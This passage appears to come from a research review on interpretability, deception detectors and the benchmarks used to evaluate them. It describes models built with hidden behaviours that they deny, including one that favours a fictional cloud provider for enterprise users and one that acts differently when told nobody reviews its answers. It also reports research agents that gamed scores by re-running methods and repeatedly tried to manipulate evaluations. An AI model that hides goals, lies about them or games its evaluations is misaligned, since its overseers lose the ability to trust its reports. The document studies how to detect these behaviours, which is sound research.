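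An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Do the planted behaviours make a fair test?

An auditing game depends on the target model having the behaviour its creators intended. If the model seldom shows that behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing may be describing it correctly and still lose. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this and found that all their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more than the original Llama did, though some behaviours appear only in particular contexts.

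Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, were stricter about which AuditBench models they used. From the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues had built from Qwen3 14B, they selected seven according to how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with ordinary Qwen3 14B. These seven cover half of the benchmark's 14 behaviours. This doesn't show that the Llama models behind the published success rates are faulty, but other researchers should probably make the same check before counting a failure against a tool.

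Kane and colleagues' own method is to train a model briefly on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. The difference between the seven AuditBench models and ordinary Qwen3 14B was clearest when 10 to 20 per cent of the trainable weights could change.

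Kane and colleagues also built five models whose hidden behaviour appears only when the prompt says that nobody will review the responses. Ten black-box attacks, including several kinds of prefilling, could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but limited training could. This suggests that the success of black-box tools on AuditBench depends partly on how easily its models reveal their behaviour. A weakness of limited training is that the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour and prepare examples of it. They have not compared limited training with other methods in a realistic audit.

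### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. The method uses no planted behaviours. The experimenter creates the counterfactual input by editing the text rather than the activations.

One of their cases concerns a small function in a computer program:

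randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result ranges from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, one of which gave it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

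An automated system called CHIVE finds such cases. It samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. An AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and a separate judge reviews the evidence. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

The system turns these experiments into claims that an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, which excludes unclear cases in between. Renaming the parameters removed the mistake from 25 of the 30 responses, a change of about 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from edits the investigating agent thought worth trying.

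An AI agent is given the conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline agent sees nothing else. The others can consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. Each call to the NLA or SAE can cover 32 tokens, and the SAE returns the 15 most active latents for each token, with a description of what they seem to mean. The agents can read activations but not change them, because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

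None of the three tools improved on the baseline, either for Gemma 3 27B or for the smaller Qwen3 8B. The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, and replacing it with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this did not help either. The agents did use the tools. Some outputs led them to the right answer, but others misled them or left out the relevant information, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

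The NLA descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the resulting behaviour. But among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6 per cent had a description stating that one caused the other. The predictor still had to guess the connection, and it could often make the same guess from the conversation alone.

This may explain why NLAs helped in the auditing game but not in the counterfactual test. In the game, an auditor could win if the description named a concept that did not appear in the conversation, such as reward-model bias. In the counterfactual test, the conversation usually makes the relevant concepts obvious, and the difficulty is working out which ones the behaviour depends on. Success at finding hidden concepts is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain causes.

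The test excludes steering and activation patching, the methods best suited to establishing causes, and covers only behaviour that changes when someone edits the prompt. Predicting an edit's effect is also not useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the measured outcomes to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models became substantially better at this, even for prompts from a different source. They also improved on an older test in which researchers plant a hint in a question and ask the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. A model may learn to predict this from general patterns in how prompts affect responses, so the improvement does not show that the model has access to its own reasoning.

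## What happens when the concept being searched for has no clear definition?

An auditing game has a right answer because somebody deliberately trained a specific behaviour into the model. Developers worry more about deception that nobody trained in deliberately. Testing a detector for such deception requires examples labelled as deceptive or honest, and researchers disagree about how to label many of the available examples. One deception probe scored almost perfectly on one dataset and worse than chance on another.

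### Beliefs and mechanisms

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) begins by describing a strategically deceptive system as one that acts on beliefs about what others think and how they will react, like a thief who steals only when nobody is watching. A model trained to always say that the sky is green is not strategically deceptive, because it would say so no matter who was listening.

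Calling a model deceptive means describing it as an agent with beliefs and desires, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. Interpretability research describes how the network computes its output, step by step. Angelou and Smith argue that nobody knows how the two kinds of description are related, and that even with many more interpretability results, researchers might still be unable to build a reliable deception detector.

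A concept is easiest to find when there is a "simple correspondence", where one internal quantity matches one mental state. Refusal comes close, because researchers have found a direction in activation space that reliably makes a model refuse a request. Deception might consist of several simpler states, each with its own mechanism. Or the network might implement it differently depending on a question's phrasing, so a detector built on one mechanism would miss the others.

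A model might also have no separate mechanism for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though no part of the program represents that idea. An opponent could still predict its play by assuming that it likes discovered attacks.

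In the comments on *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a reader objected that researchers can make progress on particular mental states without a general theory, as they did with refusal. Smith conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples might not need such a theory. But he added that someone still has to decide which examples are lies, and that lying involves belief.

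### One probe, two accuracies

Suppose a probe on a model's activations flags 35 of 100 outputs. One researcher labels each output by whether it is false, and another by whether the model intended to mislead.

| Type of output | Number | False? | Intended to mislead? | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true answers | 40 | No | No | 0 |
| Lies | 20 | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Honest mistakes | 15 | Yes | No | 0 |
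| False lines in a role-play | 15 | Yes | No | 15 |
| True but misleading answers | 10 | No | Yes | 0 |

If the label is "false", the probe classifies 85 outputs correctly, missing only the honest mistakes. If the label is "intended to mislead", it classifies 75 correctly, because it wrongly flags the role-play and misses the misleading truths. A detector that never flagged anything would get 50 and 70 right, so the probe looks useful under the first label and nearly useless under the second. The second score would rise from 75 to 90, with no change to the probe, if the researcher decided that a model playing a liar does intend to mislead.

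Neither score shows what the probe responds to. It flagged exactly the outputs where the model said something it presumably knew to be false, so a third researcher could choose the label "knowing falsehood" and report 100 per cent. But suppose that all 35 flagged outputs came from prompts that gave the model a character to play, and none of the others did. A probe that detected only whether the model was playing a character would also get 100 per cent. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need true statements made in character, which this test set lacks.

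### Why researchers disagree about the labels

Smith and colleagues find similar ambiguities in the datasets for testing deception detectors. In some cases, it is unclear whether the deception is planned. A stick insect, for example, fools predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to test this is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner looks sceptical. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, which is probably also a learned reflex. A detector that detects this reflex might miss a model that plans to deceive.

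Role-play complicates MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one item, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility under the White House has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

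A prompt can also change what a model believes, or at least appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK characters. A dataset that labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore mislabel a sincere mistake.

These ambiguities are harder to resolve in models than in animals. We can assume that a dog wants food and then infer its beliefs from what it does. Researchers know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so they have to infer its beliefs and desires together. A chatbot also only produces text, so there may be no separate action that contradicts its words.

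### How probe scores change with the dataset

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used type of deception probe on ten datasets. The probe is trained on the same factual statements paired with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The paper reports AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUC was 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive.

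The researchers then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the set of facts. In effect, the instructions served as the probe's definition of deception. Using instructions for specific types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but only when the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so anyone who used only one of those nine could have concluded that the problem was solved.

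A probe trained on instructions may detect only the instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that such probes did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers. When the researchers inserted responses that stated no value, and so could not be lies, the probes still distinguished which instruction the model had received.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, first labelled responses using simple signals, such as whether an answer changed under pressure. When GPT-5 rechecked the responses with full background information, about a quarter of the labels changed. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUC was 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Detection transferred best to lies that superficially resembled those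 in the training data. For example, training on false denials of one ability helped detect a model pretending to be bad at chess.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that probes trained on several types of truth failed on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on every dataset, so different lies may share a common direction even if training on one type does not find it.

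### Does the model believe what it denies?

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false in that context. They surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. So they trained 13 models that discuss their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One has learned that its user is female and denies knowing this, but it uses the feminine form, "je suis allée", when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French.

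Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Chance is 0.5. A judge that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. This selection is hard to avoid because confirming that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection.

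Four months later, another group got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model and an eighth of its own. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, replaced "deception" with "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes is false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
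- The model states it when the researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

Labelling a transcript with the first kind of evidence requires no knowledge of the model, so the group could assemble 163,016 labelled transcripts. Its probes had an AUC above 0.90 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hide what they believe about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at maths. The larger and more varied training set may explain much of the improvement. The researchers also excluded lies that a monitor could not confirm from the model's reasoning, and AUC, unlike balanced accuracy, does not depend on where the threshold is set. But a simple baseline matched the main probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. It asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probabilities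 of the two possible replies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths model does not always believe it has the hidden goal, in which case its denials are honest and the labels are wrong. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the bad maths, which is some evidence for this. Without such evidence, anyone could excuse a detector's failure by saying the model had not believed it was lying.

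The researchers' own model steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, behaves normally with free users, and denies having this goal to both groups. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the probe caught 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2 per cent of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model has a different persona for free users, which "believes" that it has no hidden goal. If so, whether the denials to free users are lies depends on whether beliefs belong to the network or to the persona.

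von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle this by stipulation. A model lies if it contradicts what its default assistant persona believes, even when it is playing someone who disagrees. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, some as ordinary assistants and some as characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. They also placed the assistant's true answers after the character's prompt, which supplies the true statements in character that the invented test set lacked. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially under this condition.

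Three further tests helped explain why. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it, so a probe that has learned to detect disobedience will label the correct answer a lie. The other two tests separate truth from how likely an answer is and from what a character privately believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test, but a new linear probe passed all three, so the failures do not prove that detecting lies is impossible under this definition.

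### "Feature" and "mechanistic"

Some of the field's own technical terms also lack clear definitions. According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of a circuit, because they disagree about the right level at which to study a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the word can also refer to either a part of the network or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. A network could respond reliably to the bridge without any one part devoted to it, just as a model could deceive people without a variable for deception.

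Sharkey and colleagues note that people also use "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. Their own definition is research on the mechanisms that let networks generalise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no clear definition of "mechanistic" either. Winer, writing for ARC, says its rule against extrapolating from samples extends to every part of the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, for instance, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. He also associates "mechanistic" with dividing a network into simple pieces that cannot produce deception together. Studying neurons one at a time would not be enough, because any deception would lie in how they interact.

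The vagueness of "mechanistic" has caused fewer problems than the vagueness of "deception". ARC can measure an estimate's error without deciding whether the method that produced it is mechanistic, and needs the word mainly to exclude disguised forms of sampling. But nobody can calculate a deception detector's accuracy without first deciding which outputs are deceptive.

### A vague concept, missing labels or a bad metric

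A disappointing or misleading benchmark result can have several causes that need different remedies, and one of them is a vague concept. If two researchers knew everything about a network and its training but still disagreed about whether an output was deceptive, the concept of deception would be vague. This is clearest when the model is role-playing. More data would not settle the disagreement, because someone has to choose a definition.

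A concept can be clear even when labels for it are missing, as when two people would agree on whether it applies if they had the necessary information. For example, "the model knows that its user is female" is fairly clear, but Cooney and colleagues had to build a special model to get reliable labels for it. It can be hard to tell whether a concept is vague or only lacks labels. Smith and colleagues suspect that there may sometimes be no fact about exactly what a model believes.

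A metric can be bad even when the concept is clear and the labels are correct. If every lie in a dataset follows one prompt and every true answer follows another, a probe can score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. Researchers can also calculate a good metric incorrectly. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for a well-known 2025 probe. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent fell from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

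### What each response gives up

Researchers can define deception by intervention, for example as whatever internal quantity makes a model deceptive when they increase it and honest when they reduce it. This gives a clear test but assumes that such a quantity exists. The quantity that controls deception may also be a poor detector of it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a mismatch between detection and control in its experiments. Researchers can instead intervene on the situation, as with the sceptical dog owner, and see whether the model stops deceiving when deception would no longer work. This requires rerunning the situation, which a monitor watching a live system may not be able to do.

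Researchers who train a model to lie know what behaviour they implanted, but not what the model believes. A detector that works on implanted lies may also fail on lies that arise in ordinary training.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend using several narrower definitions of deception, each matched to a particular danger, such as a model that conceals its abilities. Developers would then know what each detector is for, but they could miss a kind of deception that nobody had listed. "Knowing falsehood", another narrower definition, excludes true but misleading statements. In the comments on Angelou and Smith's post, Smith said it would also miss a speaker who says whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true.

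Researchers could also drop the concept and predict behaviour instead. Smith and colleagues suggest measuring whether a model acts differently when it has more reason to think that someone is testing it. This needs no theory of belief, but the reason for a behaviour can matter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a model that introduces a security flaw into monitoring code. If the model was scheming, its developers should raise the alarm, but if it was confused, they only need to fix the problem. The two explanations predict different behaviour in other situations, so predicting behaviour across enough situations would capture much of what people mean by deception.

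Angelou and Smith prefer to do more conceptual work first. They propose dividing strategic deception into abilities that researchers can study separately, such as modelling oneself, modelling the user and pursuing long-term goals. This takes time, and some of these abilities may have no simple mechanism either. In reply to the objection about waiting for a general theory, Angelou argued that the tools may not be ready before models can carry out a deceptive plan, so researchers should study the relationship between beliefs and mechanisms now.

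The alternative is to expect measurement to improve the concept. The Google DeepMind team hopes that careful experiments will clarify the ideas of goals, intentions and beliefs that alignment researchers have borrowed from human psychology. There is precedent for this, since people built useful thermometers long before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature. Measurement has begun to clarify the concept of deception too. The free-user result, for instance, forced researchers to choose whose beliefs count, a choice they could overlook when they spoke of "what the model believes". But deception probes still disagree about which of two answers is the lie more often than early thermometers disagreed about which of two things was hotter.

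## Have well-defined problems sped up research?

One argument for well-defined problems is that they speed up research. This could mean that scores rise sooner, that more people can contribute, or that researchers understand networks better, but these don't always happen together. For example, in 2026 an AI agent substantially raised the best score on a synthetic SAE benchmark in about two days, but nobody has shown that its changes improve SAEs for real language models.

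### ARC's account of its own progress

The most direct testimony comes from a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who wrote that progress there in 2025 was the fastest since they first interned in 2022. Winer (2026) credits ARC's adoption of the matching sampling principle, which produced "a host of concrete technical problems". Progress on those problems clarified the larger plan, which led to more technical progress. Winer also finds the work easy to divide among specialists. ARC could ask one academic to extend its MLP results to transformers, another to study Turing machines, and a third to study a system from condensed matter physics.

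These judgements come from people who chose the target and believe in it. They may be right, but nobody can compare ARC's progress in 2025 with the progress it would have made without the principle. AI models also became much better at mathematics over this period, which may explain some of the progress, and an OpenAI model found the counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture. This partly supports ARC's case, though, because someone had to state the conjecture precisely before a model could refute it and a computer could check the refutation.

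### Have more people joined in?

Mueller and colleagues hoped that MIB's public leaderboards would encourage progress. Scores rose in the 2025 shared task, but only four teams entered its two tracks, a number that Arad and colleagues call relatively small. Other researchers have used MIB in their own papers without entering the shared task, so the number of teams understates its influence. Nobody knows how many of these researchers would have worked on circuits without MIB.

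ARC has tried offering prize money in its contest on random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, reports in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) that the total prize pool has passed $150,000 and that the networks now have 32 layers instead of 8. The computing budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network. The extra depth makes the problem much harder, since depth was the main weakness of ARC's own method.

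The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recognizes that the highest-scoring methods may not teach it the most. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $30,000 for the methods that most improve its understanding, chosen at ARC's discretion. ARC is less interested in fine-tuned constants and "opaque LLM-optimized code", even though either might win on score.

Martian, an interpretability company, has offered $1 million for work on four gaps in the field. It thinks explanations often fail to generalise beyond the examples used to develop them, engineers seldom find them useful, successes cover only narrow tasks, and the methods do not scale to the largest models. The prize focuses on models that write code, because researchers can run a program, inspect its intermediate states and test its output. Martian also wants benchmarks that compare interpretability tools with simple alternatives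 such as prompting and linear probes.

None of the four gaps is yet a well-defined problem. "Does not scale", for example, has no scoring rule, so the judges will have to decide how much progress a paper makes. Martian is paying partly for better problem definitions.

### What a ranking can establish

The best-known precedent is ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom of the 2010s. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, agrees that ImageNet worked. But in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he calls this an observation made in hindsight rather than a scientific lesson, because benchmarks followed no scientific principles and researchers broke the statistical rules for using them.

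Hardt argues that ImageNet's useful product was its ranking of models. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they retrained the main models of the period on it, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, by contrast, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

Interpretability rankings have not been this stable. The order of SAE designs changed from one artificial dataset to another, and on several tests of similar SAEs, the top-scoring SAE changed with the random seed. Unlike ImageNet, which had a label for every picture, a benchmark that scores circuits by faithfulness has no label for the true circuit in a language model, so even a stable ranking could favour the wrong method.

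Another problem with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding weaker methods can change which method leads. Suppose a leaderboard orders methods by their average position on three tasks. Method X beats method Y on two tasks and loses on the third, so X leads with an average position of 1.33 to Y's 1.67. Two weaker methods then enter, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between Y and X on the third. X drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2, while Y's stays at 1.67, so Y now leads. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular language-model benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way.

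### Agents that explain circuits

AI agents benefit more than people from a score that a program can calculate, because they can make an attempt, measure it and try again at any hour. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can explain a circuit that someone has already found. They used 84 small networks from InterpBench, with 163 circuit components in total.

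The agent receives the circuit and examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It has to describe each component, give it one of five labels, and work out the overall task. For the network that tracks the fraction of "x" tokens, for example, a correct description would be that the MLP marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks.

Khan and colleagues' system, HyVE, observes a component, then proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, with at most three proposals per component. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3 8B, where human raters judged the descriptions.

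| Model running the agent | Component labels right | Overall tasks right | Code that ran without error | Llama components fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

All four models did better than the 44 per cent they would have scored by always choosing the most common label, so they learned something about the components. Every model except Qwen usually started with hypotheses that fitted what it had observed. Most of the failures came later, when the agents tested their hypotheses. For instance, one agent studying a network that flags spam keywords proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier words. It then planned to patch the MLP and ablate one neuron, which would not have tested that claim. GPT-5.4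 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it did not load the network and guessed from the examples. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has explained anything about the mechanism.

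Gemini was the best at identifying tasks on the benchmark but by far the worst on Llama, where it often mistook activations that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but a difference this large suggests that success on the small networks may not transfer.

One problem with grading agents against published explanations of real circuits is that the agents may have memorized them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 did fairly well on six published analyses. But Claude could also recall which heads the IOI circuit contains and what they do. The agent's accuracy fell when the researchers heavily scrambled its experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone.

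The published answers were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a previous token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

### Agents that work on sparse autoencoders

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to find the SAE latent that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings. Each dictionary had 131,072 latents. The agents wrote their own test sentences, saw which latents were active on them, and submitted one latent. The score averages three measures: how prominent the latent is compared with an expert's choice, how well it separates the concept from similar texts, and how strongly it steers the model towards the concept.

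The best agent, running on Kimi K3, averaged 65.8, while the experts' choices averaged 85.6. Agents came close to the experts at separating texts (a best score of 92.9, against 98.9) but not at steering (31.5, against 57.8). Some agents misread their own results. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese and English, then submitted a "Portuguese" latent that was more active on the English sentence.

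The score can also penalise a good answer. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, but it got 64 points to the expert's 95 because it was less active.

In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 with the harder job of improving SAEs themselves, using SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark he had built with Garriga-Alonso. F1, which measures whether latents are active at the right times, rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. This matched a classifier trained on the correct answers, which Chanin had not thought an SAE could do. Chanin supplied some of the ideas and Claude found others, including one from LISTA, a 2010 algorithm that refines the choice of latents over several steps. Chanin had never heard of it. Bussmann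 reports that his agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method.

On real language models, the LISTA change failed at one setting and was hard to distinguish from noise at gentler ones. Chanin suspects Claude overfitted its improvements to one artificial dataset. Training an SAE on that dataset takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, while properly evaluating one change on a language model can easily cost more than $1,000. Agents can therefore make the fastest progress on problems where measurement is cheapest, which may not be the problems where researchers most need progress.

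### Automated researchers and 28 people

The largest comparison between agents and human researchers concerns training, not interpretability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gave agents ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Several benchmarks measure each fault. For each benchmark, the study calculates

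share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

and combines the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They never saw one further benchmark, which the researchers kept to check whether the improvements generalised.

The leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the method closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap.

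For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that a search with feedback, even one that uses few resources, can beat a single proposal without it, but not that agents have better ideas or how people would have done with the same feedback.

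### How agents exploit a flawed score

Taking the best of many attempts inflates a score even if nobody cheats. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical random error of one point, the winner's score would be about 2.6 points too high on average. For a person who tried five such methods, the inflation would be about 1.2 points.

Some agents deliberately exploited this. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had re-run the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

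A loss that the score does not count can also go unnoticed. The agents had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check on following instructions could detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. With the reported methods, the measured instruction-following score fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but each drop was small enough to pass the check.

The results of an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), transferred less well. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the study's best method recovered 94 per cent of the performance gap on new maths tasks but only 47 per cent on code, and the gains disappeared in production. The agents tended to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets and repeatedly tried to manipulate the evaluation.

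Hidden tests and several independent benchmarks reduce these problems. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvements did not generalise. But these precautions cannot help with a research problem that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues expect some new or rare alignment failures to have none, which would leave their agents with nothing to optimise. A successful benchmark can also draw people away from such problems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how poor results on a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark contributed to a loss of funding for AI, and how ImageNet helped to reverse this in 2012.
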